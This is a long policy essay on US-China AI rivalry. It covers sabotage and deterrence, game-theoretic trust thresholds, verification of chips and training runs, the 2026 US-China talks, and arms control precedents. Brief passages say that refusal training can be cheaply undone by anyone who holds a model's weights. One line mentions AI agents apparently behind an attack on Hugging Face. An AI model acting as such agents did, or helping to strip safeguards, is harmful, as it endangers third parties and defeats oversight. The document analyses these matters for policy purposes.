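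Red lines are difficult too. Mueller accepts that a precise threat can be more credible than a vague one, but it also shows the rival how far they can safely go. American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. AI also tends to improve gradually, which makes a red line harder to define than one based on a distinct event such as a nuclear test. A ban on fully automated AI research might be the most natural line, but AI already helps with AI research, so a rival would have to judge when that help had become full automation.

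Deterrence also requires the two governments to share some beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat of sabotage restrains a state only if it already takes the threat seriously. China may not want to sabotage American projects at all, because a successful attack would destroy work it might hope to copy. Mueller suggests that it might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to better use.

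### Would sabotage stop the project?

Large data centres are currently vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could also sabotage it during construction.

Cyberattacks are less dependable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few have had a very large effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. AI may also help defenders find and repair security flaws. If security improved enough to rule out quiet sabotage, a state that wanted to stop its rival would be left with a missile strike, the most dangerous option.

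Better algorithms could make even missile strikes ineffective. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today and algorithmic progress halves that number every year. After five years, about 3,000 chips would be enough, and a government could hide those far more easily. Developers are also learning to spread training across several sites. For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim the stand-off would last indefinitely either. They disagree mostly about how much time it would gain, and nobody has a good estimate.

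A finished model is even harder to destroy than a data centre because it is a file of numbers, known as weights, that its owner can copy to other sites. An attack on the building where a company trained the model would leave those copies intact, although the company would still need chips to run them.

A state that is behind could also steal its rival's best model instead of attacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at 2 or 3 on a security scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means resisting the best-resourced governments. A state that can steal the model has much less to fear from being behind. But if the model is hard to control, the theft creates a second place where someone could lose control of it. Covert sabotage carries a similar risk, since an AI trained on corrupted data might be less predictable than the one its builders intended.

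The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little. This would make a preventive attack less tempting, but China would be less able to stop an American project it feared, and would lose the reassurance that vulnerable American data centres provide.

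### Would a strike stay limited?

Training runs are unpredictable, so a company whose new model performs poorly might not know whether anyone had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for saboteurs. But they also want each side to understand the other's actions clearly enough to avoid needless escalation, and secret attacks make that harder. They could reply that deterrence requires only a general expectation of sabotage, not proof of who did it. This expectation may be enough to discourage a project, but it would not stop a government from retaliating against the wrong country.

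Mueller thinks that nuclear weapons do much to discourage a large attack on either country's AI industry, and that the American industry is too big to cripple with a few small strikes. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, because nobody knows in advance how much damage would provoke a serious response. The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter a state that was losing the race, because it would willingly sacrifice its own weaker AI programme to destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, so a limited exchange could escalate.

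Building data centres in remote areas would spare civilians, but it might also make a rival more willing to attack the centres. According to Mueller, placing valuable targets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable, though it would be terrible for those civilians if deterrence failed.

Fearon, writing in the same collection, compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. Two governments that each believed their survival depended on superintelligence might both accept a very high risk. Suppose the losses from a nuclear war would be ten times the value of what the states are fighting over. A 1 per cent chance of one would then raise the cost of the missile strike in the table from 0.2 to 0.3, and the strike would bring no gain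 even if it were certain to succeed. A rational government should therefore be very reluctant to strike, but it might underestimate a risk as small as 1 per cent.

Because of these dangers, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In a later article, Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the general idea, claiming that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that states could deliberately build trust.

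### What happened to nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq then started a much larger secret programme, which ended only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

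Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010. Iran replaced the machines and did not go to war. This supports the view that states can use covert sabotage without much escalation, but also that sabotage only delays a rival's program.

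In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so outsiders knew less about its remaining enriched uranium. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and the United States was at war with Iran in 2026, though the two countries had other quarrels. If AI followed the same pattern, a strike on a data centre would encourage the victim to hide its next one, making it harder for the attacker to judge whether to strike again.

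None of these targets had nuclear weapons, so none could retaliate as China or the United States could. The American decision in the 1960s not to attack China may therefore be a better guide. The Kennedy administration considered destroying China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. A State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks.

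The United States held back even though China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that governments can tolerate a rival's progress. But Johnson's advisers were judging a small arsenal that could not have let China dominate the United States. Leaders who expected a rival to dominate them with superintelligence might decide differently.

### Is a decisive advantage likely?

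Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that alone had superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. They distinguish a complete monopoly on power from a lesser form of dominance that would leave the rival's nuclear deterrent in place. One of their examples of the lesser form is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let one nuclear power conquer another. His main example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Despite its wealth and military power, the United States cannot safely invade North Korea and has not persuaded its leaders to stop building nuclear weapons. An AI that made the United States many times richer would not change this unless it could also prevent every form of nuclear retaliation. If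 missiles became useless, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal.

He also thinks people underestimate how long it would take to turn a brilliant design into a working weapon, since factories would have to make it and officers would have to learn to use it. He admits that his argument would fail against an AI that could control people's minds, but he considers such an AI fanciful. His case is persuasive about conquest but weaker about coercion, since a state that answered every cyberattack with a nuclear threat would risk its own destruction.

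Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a slightly better AI may not be enough. A country might need a lead of, for example, 15 generations, and rivals who copied or stole its models would rarely let it get that far ahead. Self-improving AI could create such a lead quickly, but with a greater risk of losing control. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues for resilience and risk management instead of racing at full speed.

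A lasting decisive advantage therefore looks unlikely unless AI improves much faster than rivals can respond. But a government could still attack because it believed its rival would gain one. In the earlier example, a missile strike is worthwhile only if the product of two chances exceeds two-thirds: the chance that the rival's AI would bring the feared shift in power, and the chance that the strike would stop it. A government that put each chance at 80 per cent would hold back, because the product is only 64 per cent. Covert sabotage would need a product of just 7 per cent, so even a fairly sceptical government might try it.

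Analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely, and a RAND group led by Zachary Burdette among those who think it least likely. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, because so much depends on what leaders believe. He concedes that the American government has little influence over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims when seeking investors, and foreign governments can read those claims too.

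## How much trust does restraint need, and where could it come from?

In an assurance game, a state's trust in its rival is the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. The payoffs determine how high that probability must be before the state will hold back too.

### The two-thirds threshold

Suppose a state's payoff is 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, although mutual restraint is the outcome it wants most.

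Each side also has to guess how much the other trusts it. If Beijing thinks Washington's confidence in it is below two-thirds, it will expect Washington to race, and its best choice will be to race too, even if it has no doubts about what Washington wants.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2. Holding back would then be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so the incentives have to change before trust can help.

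Making it less disastrous to be cheated could lower the threshold. If a state that held back alone could catch up quickly and still get 1 instead of 0, it would need only 50 per cent confidence in its rival. Verification, or checking that a rival is keeping an agreement, helps more because it also makes cheating less profitable. For example, inspectors might sometimes catch a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too, leaving both with 2.

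| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 3 | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | No amount is enough |
| 25% | 55% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

In the right-hand column, inspection turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game once the chance of catching a cheat passes one in three. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to detect a rival's secret superintelligence before it is finished, because discovering it later would change nothing in the table.

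### Signals that a hostile state would not send

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, is a leading account of how rivals can build trust. In his models, some states want only security and would return cooperation, while others would exploit it, and neither side can be sure which kind it faces. A trustworthy state can reassure its rival with a costly signal, a gesture that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make because it would lose too much by doing so.

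A costly gesture of restraint shows that a state is trustworthy only if an aggressive state would lose more by making it. Suppose the rival will hold back if it feels reassured and will race otherwise. A trustworthy state, which values racing alone at 3, would get 4 instead of 2 by reassuring its rival, so it would sacrifice up to 2 to do so. An aggressive state, which values racing alone at 5, would get 5 instead of 2, so it would sacrifice up to 3. If the gesture required the same sacrifice from both, the aggressive state would therefore be willing to make it whenever the trustworthy state was. The aggressive state would lose more if, for example, the gesture meant giving up forces that are mainly useful for attack. If the trustworthy state lost 1 by making the gesture and the aggressive state lost 4, only the trustworthy state would make it.

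Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and these concessions were weaker evidence of Gorbachev's intentions if he could no longer afford the forces.

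The tank divisions have no obvious AI equivalent. Deleting a model sacrifices nothing if a copy survives elsewhere. Giving up a large number of chips would be expensive, but it would hurt a peaceful state's economy as well as an aggressive state's army, so it might not show which kind of state was giving them up.

### Promising restraint before winning

Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince a rival that it would not use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. In their game, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival waits, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ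 in when the leader takes a loss.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Does it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI obey rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that work | No |
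| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from dominance |

Suppose dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and each state would lose 4 in a war. A penalty of 10 for breaking the promise would make even an aggressive leader keep it, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. A sunk cost can't provide that assurance. An aggressive leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 14 to avoid the war and then dominate, while a restrained leader would accept at most 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival couldn't use it to tell them apart.

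The penalties that work in the model may be impossible to arrange. Reputation matters to a state that needs other countries' cooperation, but a state that dominated the world might not need that cooperation. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it.

A restrained leader can also turn aggressive later. If the rival would lose 4 from a war and 20 from being dominated, it does better to wait only when it thinks the chance of this change is no more than 4 divided by 20, or 20 per cent. It therefore needs at least 80 per cent trust that the leader will stay restrained. If the loss from war were 15 instead of 4, 25 per cent trust would be enough. Nuclear weapons therefore reduce the trust needed, because they make a preventive war so destructive.

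Uncertainty also makes a rival more willing to wait. The 20 per cent limit applies to a rival that is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage. A real government might see a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent, which is below the limit, so the rival would wait. This is why Patell and Guest think several weak measures together might be enough, even though none of them would reassure a government that expected the worst.

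Some of their measures are fairly ordinary. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, reduce the secrecy around weapons designed with AI, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The consultation requirement would need careful drafting, because an earlier bill covered only combat expected to last more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might be over sooner. New rules could also lead a rival to fear that the United States already had such weapons.

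Their bolder ideas would change what the United States could do. It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. An American government with overwhelming power might take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Another idea is "active shields", weapons with a lock that lets them fire only after an enemy attacks. The rival would have to be sure that nobody could remove the lock or release it by faking an attack, and that the United States had few unlocked weapons. A lock that disabled a missile over certain territory would be simpler, since it would only need to detect the missile's location.

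Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept these bolder ideas today. They also leave open how China could make similar promises, and an agreement would need both sides to make them.

### What could inspectors check?

Chips are the easiest part of AI to verify, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and record where it goes. Large data centres are also hard to hide. An advanced chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellites can see the power lines and cooling equipment that a site of that size needs. A site with 3,000 chips needs only about 4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial building.

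To enforce limits on training, inspectors also must know what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), which Patell and Guest draw on, describes six largely independent ways to check this. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Some of this technology does not exist yet. Patell and Guest report that chips that can enforce such limits themselves could take several years to develop.

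Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a state secretly used 1 per cent of its registered chips for a forbidden training run, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But checking registered chips would not reveal a data centre full of unregistered ones. Confirming that no such data centres exist is the hardest part of verification, and it might require intrusive searches. American and Chinese companies would also fear that inspectors from the other country might learn how their models work.

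A finished model is even harder to check. Inspectors could test whether it refuses to help plan an attack, but the result would only show how that copy behaved on that day, because anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

Outsiders can sometimes count deployed drones and estimate their range, but they can't see whether the software waits for a person's approval. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who study arms control, proposed that militaries keep sealed electronic records of each attack, so that investigators could later check that a person had ordered it. Such records might deter cheating, but they wouldn't help against weapons secretly built to keep none.

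Limits on large training runs are therefore much easier to verify than promises of human control over weapons, but Washington and Beijing have had their most successful discussions about human control.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement was useful but probably easy to make, since neither leader had any obvious wish to give up that decision. Biden also left office two months later. The statement covers the decision to launch but not the software that detects an attack or advises the president.

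Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together scholars and former officials to discuss AI and security. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, suggests steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Exchanges like this can give officials a shared vocabulary and show them which proposals the other side might accept. They are weak evidence of trust between the governments, because the participants can't commit either military to anything.

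When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese text said "AI". More importantly, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

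The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans in more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing test methods is a sensible place to start because it could help both countries without revealing much about their best models.

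Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version is much weaker, because a general who approved a campaign in the morning would satisfy it even if drones chose every target for the rest of the day.

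VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military operations. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

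The understanding may also require little new. A 2023 Pentagon directive already required the American armed forces to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without requiring a person to approve each attack. If the understanding requires no more than that, the United States could keep it without changing its policy, and China would learn nothing about American intentions from seeing it kept.

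Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Bessent says much the same. The position is coherent, because two states can compete over who has the better drones and still agree that neither wants an accidental war. But such an agreement does little to persuade either that the other would slow down.

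### Hotlines and rules at sea

Lonergan argues that the September agreement is best judged as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Two examples from the Cold War are encouraging.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, important messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive and be decoded. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. It carried written messages, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the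 war.

Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, practised attacks and sometimes collided. The agreement banned mock attacks, set rules for manoeuvring near the other side's ships and had naval officers meet every year to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

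Neither measure required much trust, because both navies wanted fewer collisions and both crews saw any that happened. With AI, one side may not see an incident, and both may be unsure of its cause, as OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents suggests. A useful AI agreement would have to specify what a government should report while it is still unsure what happened.

Autonomous ships and aircraft are closer to the naval case. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on them modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States might, for example, agree on how close an uncrewed vessel may come to a warship, or on a signal that no crew is aboard. Each side could see for itself whether the other was following such rules.

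The United States and China already have some arrangements of this kind. Their militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month, according to a Chinese state newspaper report, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). But these contacts tend to break down when relations are bad, so they could be missing when they are most needed. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

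### Do such pledges bind anyone?

Sceptics can point out that none of the American and Chinese statements on AI provides for inspections or penalties. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on the same day has the same weakness. In it, the three leaders repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the words on nuclear war but told reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

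Game theory also supports the sceptics. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a state that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races too, so it will promise restraint anyway. A state that intends to hold back will make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in 1990.

Military pressure could also make the Shenzhen understanding meaningless without anyone openly breaking it. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Each army could then still report that a human was involved in every decision.

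But these objections apply mainly to promises not to race. A hotline or a rule about ships can work between governments that intend to keep competing, if both want to avoid an accidental war. Governments can also sometimes check what they are told over a hotline. Soviet forces near the Liberty had some chance of seeing where Johnson's aircraft went, so a lie would have been risky.

Non-binding pledges can also help governments reach better ones. Patell and Guest call private assurances "cheap talk" but still think regular diplomacy is worthwhile, because governments need somewhere to negotiate more demanding commitments and to learn whether the other side believes them. The superpowers set up their hotline nine years before they agreed to limit missiles. This doesn't prove that the hotline led to the agreement, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear arsenal in between.

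The incident channel could produce better evidence of good faith than any statement so far. If a government used it to report an embarrassing AI failure before its rival had noticed, it would be revealing a weakness in its own systems. A government that wanted to pass off deliberate attacks as accidents would be reluctant to share such details, because they would help its rival recognise a false excuse later.

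## Does it matter how early states act?

Governments take years to build trust, and military AI keeps changing in the meantime. The weapons they hope to limit may already be in service by the time they trust each other, but if they act sooner, they may limit the wrong thing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the choice between acting early and acting late in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think the problem was insurmountable, and he favoured rules that governments could adapt to new evidence.

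The main argument for acting early is that fewer people would resist a limit. Before a weapon enters service, no company depends on selling it and no general commands a force built around it. Nobody knows which country will be best at making it either, so a limit doesn't require anyone to give up a lead. Fewer states also need to agree. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that arms control agreements are harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology, or when one party's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat.

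The case against acting early is that negotiators may not yet know what to limit or how to check compliance. An early rule might ban something harmless and leave the dangerous version legal. Leaders also seldom give up a weapon because of a danger they can't yet see. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and after scientists had found fallout in milk and children's teeth.

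Suppose negotiators today have a 50 per cent chance of drafting a rule that covers the real danger, and a 40 per cent chance of persuading the great powers to accept it. They would have a 20 per cent chance of a useful treaty. In five years, their chance of drafting the right rule might rise to 90 per cent, but if the chance of acceptance had fallen to 15 per cent, their overall chance would be 13.5 per cent. Waiting would be better if the chance of acceptance stayed above 22 per cent, which it might if an accident had frightened everyone.

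### What happened to earlier limits

The table compares seven attempts to limit weapons at different stages of their development.

| Attempt | Stage of the technology | Could rivals check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Modern battleships in service for about 15 years | Yes | Lasted until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons, 1946 | One country had the bomb | Only with intrusive inspection | Never adopted |
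| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Bombs in orbit possible but not deployed | Partly | No known bomb in orbit |
| Talks on multiple warheads, 1969–72 | American tests, then deployment | Tests yes, deployed warheads no | No limit agreed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Early deployment | Yes | Lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Decades of military research | No | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
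| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes and a first product | No inspections | No known widespread use |

The Outer Space Treaty and the laser ban are the best examples of early success, but neither required armies to give up much. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and a missile is cheaper and more accurate. The laser ban covers weapons designed to blind people permanently but allows range-finders and other military lasers. Still, armies had some interest in both weapons. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit, and in 1995 the United States was developing blinding lasers while a Chinese company offered one for sale. The bans therefore probably made some difference, though they might not have survived if the weapons had been more useful.

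The space treaty is now under strain. Since 2024, the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denies. The General Assembly reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit that year by 167 votes to 4, with Russia voting against, according to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

The Baruch Plan came early too, but the United States already had a lead. In June 1946 it proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and promised to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan that required eliminating the bombs first. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*,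 call the failure "overdetermined", because the two governments mistrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from an agreement.

Hiroshima had shown the danger less than a year before Baruch presented his plan, so a visible disaster isn't always enough to produce an agreement. There was an earlier opportunity in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, when the physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of an arms race to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. They chose to keep the project secret from Moscow. Soviet spies were already reporting on it, so nobody can say whether openness would have reassured Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this history is a single case.

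Multiple warheads are better evidence that timing matters. In August 1968 the United States first tested a missile that could send several warheads to separate targets. A ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to check then, because each superpower tracked the other's tests. Once the missiles were in their silos, satellites could not show how many warheads each one carried. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban with inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow rejected. Moscow proposed a ban that still allowed testing, which would have let it catch up. The American missiles entered service that year, and the Soviet ones followed in the mid-1970s. The two countries capped their missile launchers in 1972, but each at least doubled its strategic warheads during the decade. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder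 about the consequences of multiple warheads.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in 1972 along with the cap on launchers, fared better because missile defence needed enormous radars that satellites could see. American satellites found one that the Soviet Union was building in a forbidden place, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The defences of the time also worked poorly, so neither side gave up much by limiting them.

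Battleships were easy to count, which helped the Washington Naval Treaty succeed even though it came late. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, and the powers scrapped ships to meet those limits. The United States had been on course to have the strongest fleet, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it, so the government could trade away ships it might never have finished. It could trade away the Pentagon's drone programme in the same way, since Congress doesn't want to fund most of that either.

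However, the treaty restrained battleships better than aircraft carriers, which were a newer weapon. It let countries convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers, and two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor began as such ships. Japan had announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which shows that even a well-designed limit depends on governments continuing to support it.

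The Biological Weapons Convention failed for a different reason, its lack of inspections. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union had no American arsenal to match. It signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major arms agreements outside the nuclear field have required verification since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one, now abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe.

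Acting early is therefore neither necessary nor enough. The limits that lasted covered weapons that were easy to count or not very useful. Early action matters most when a weapon becomes harder to monitor as it matures, and weapons that depend on software are likely to have this problem.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They have not banned another type of weapon since the laser ban in 1995.

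In 2013, the members first agreed to hold expert meetings (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). When a formal group of government experts first met in 2017, UN officials said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and the United States thought it "premature" to define them (Voice of America's *UN Panel Agrees to Move Ahead With Debate on 'Killer Robots'*). Campaigners wanted a treaty by the end of 2019. At the 2021 review conference, a majority of members called for limits for the first time (The Indian Express' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction. A push to ban them is growing*, 2021), but the United States and Russia opposed them. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support (Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban*, 2021).

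Supporters of a treaty have done better in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and another by 166 to 3 in 2024, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the Assembly's disarmament committee. But Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the countries with the most advanced weapons can ignore them.

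The experts have answered some of the objections to acting early. Their *Rolling text* (2025) includes a provisional definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. They adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, but the compromise required concessions. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* says American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down".

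The review conference of November 2026 had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations that would finish within a year, while the United States suggested a five-year process. The members gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, because some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports.

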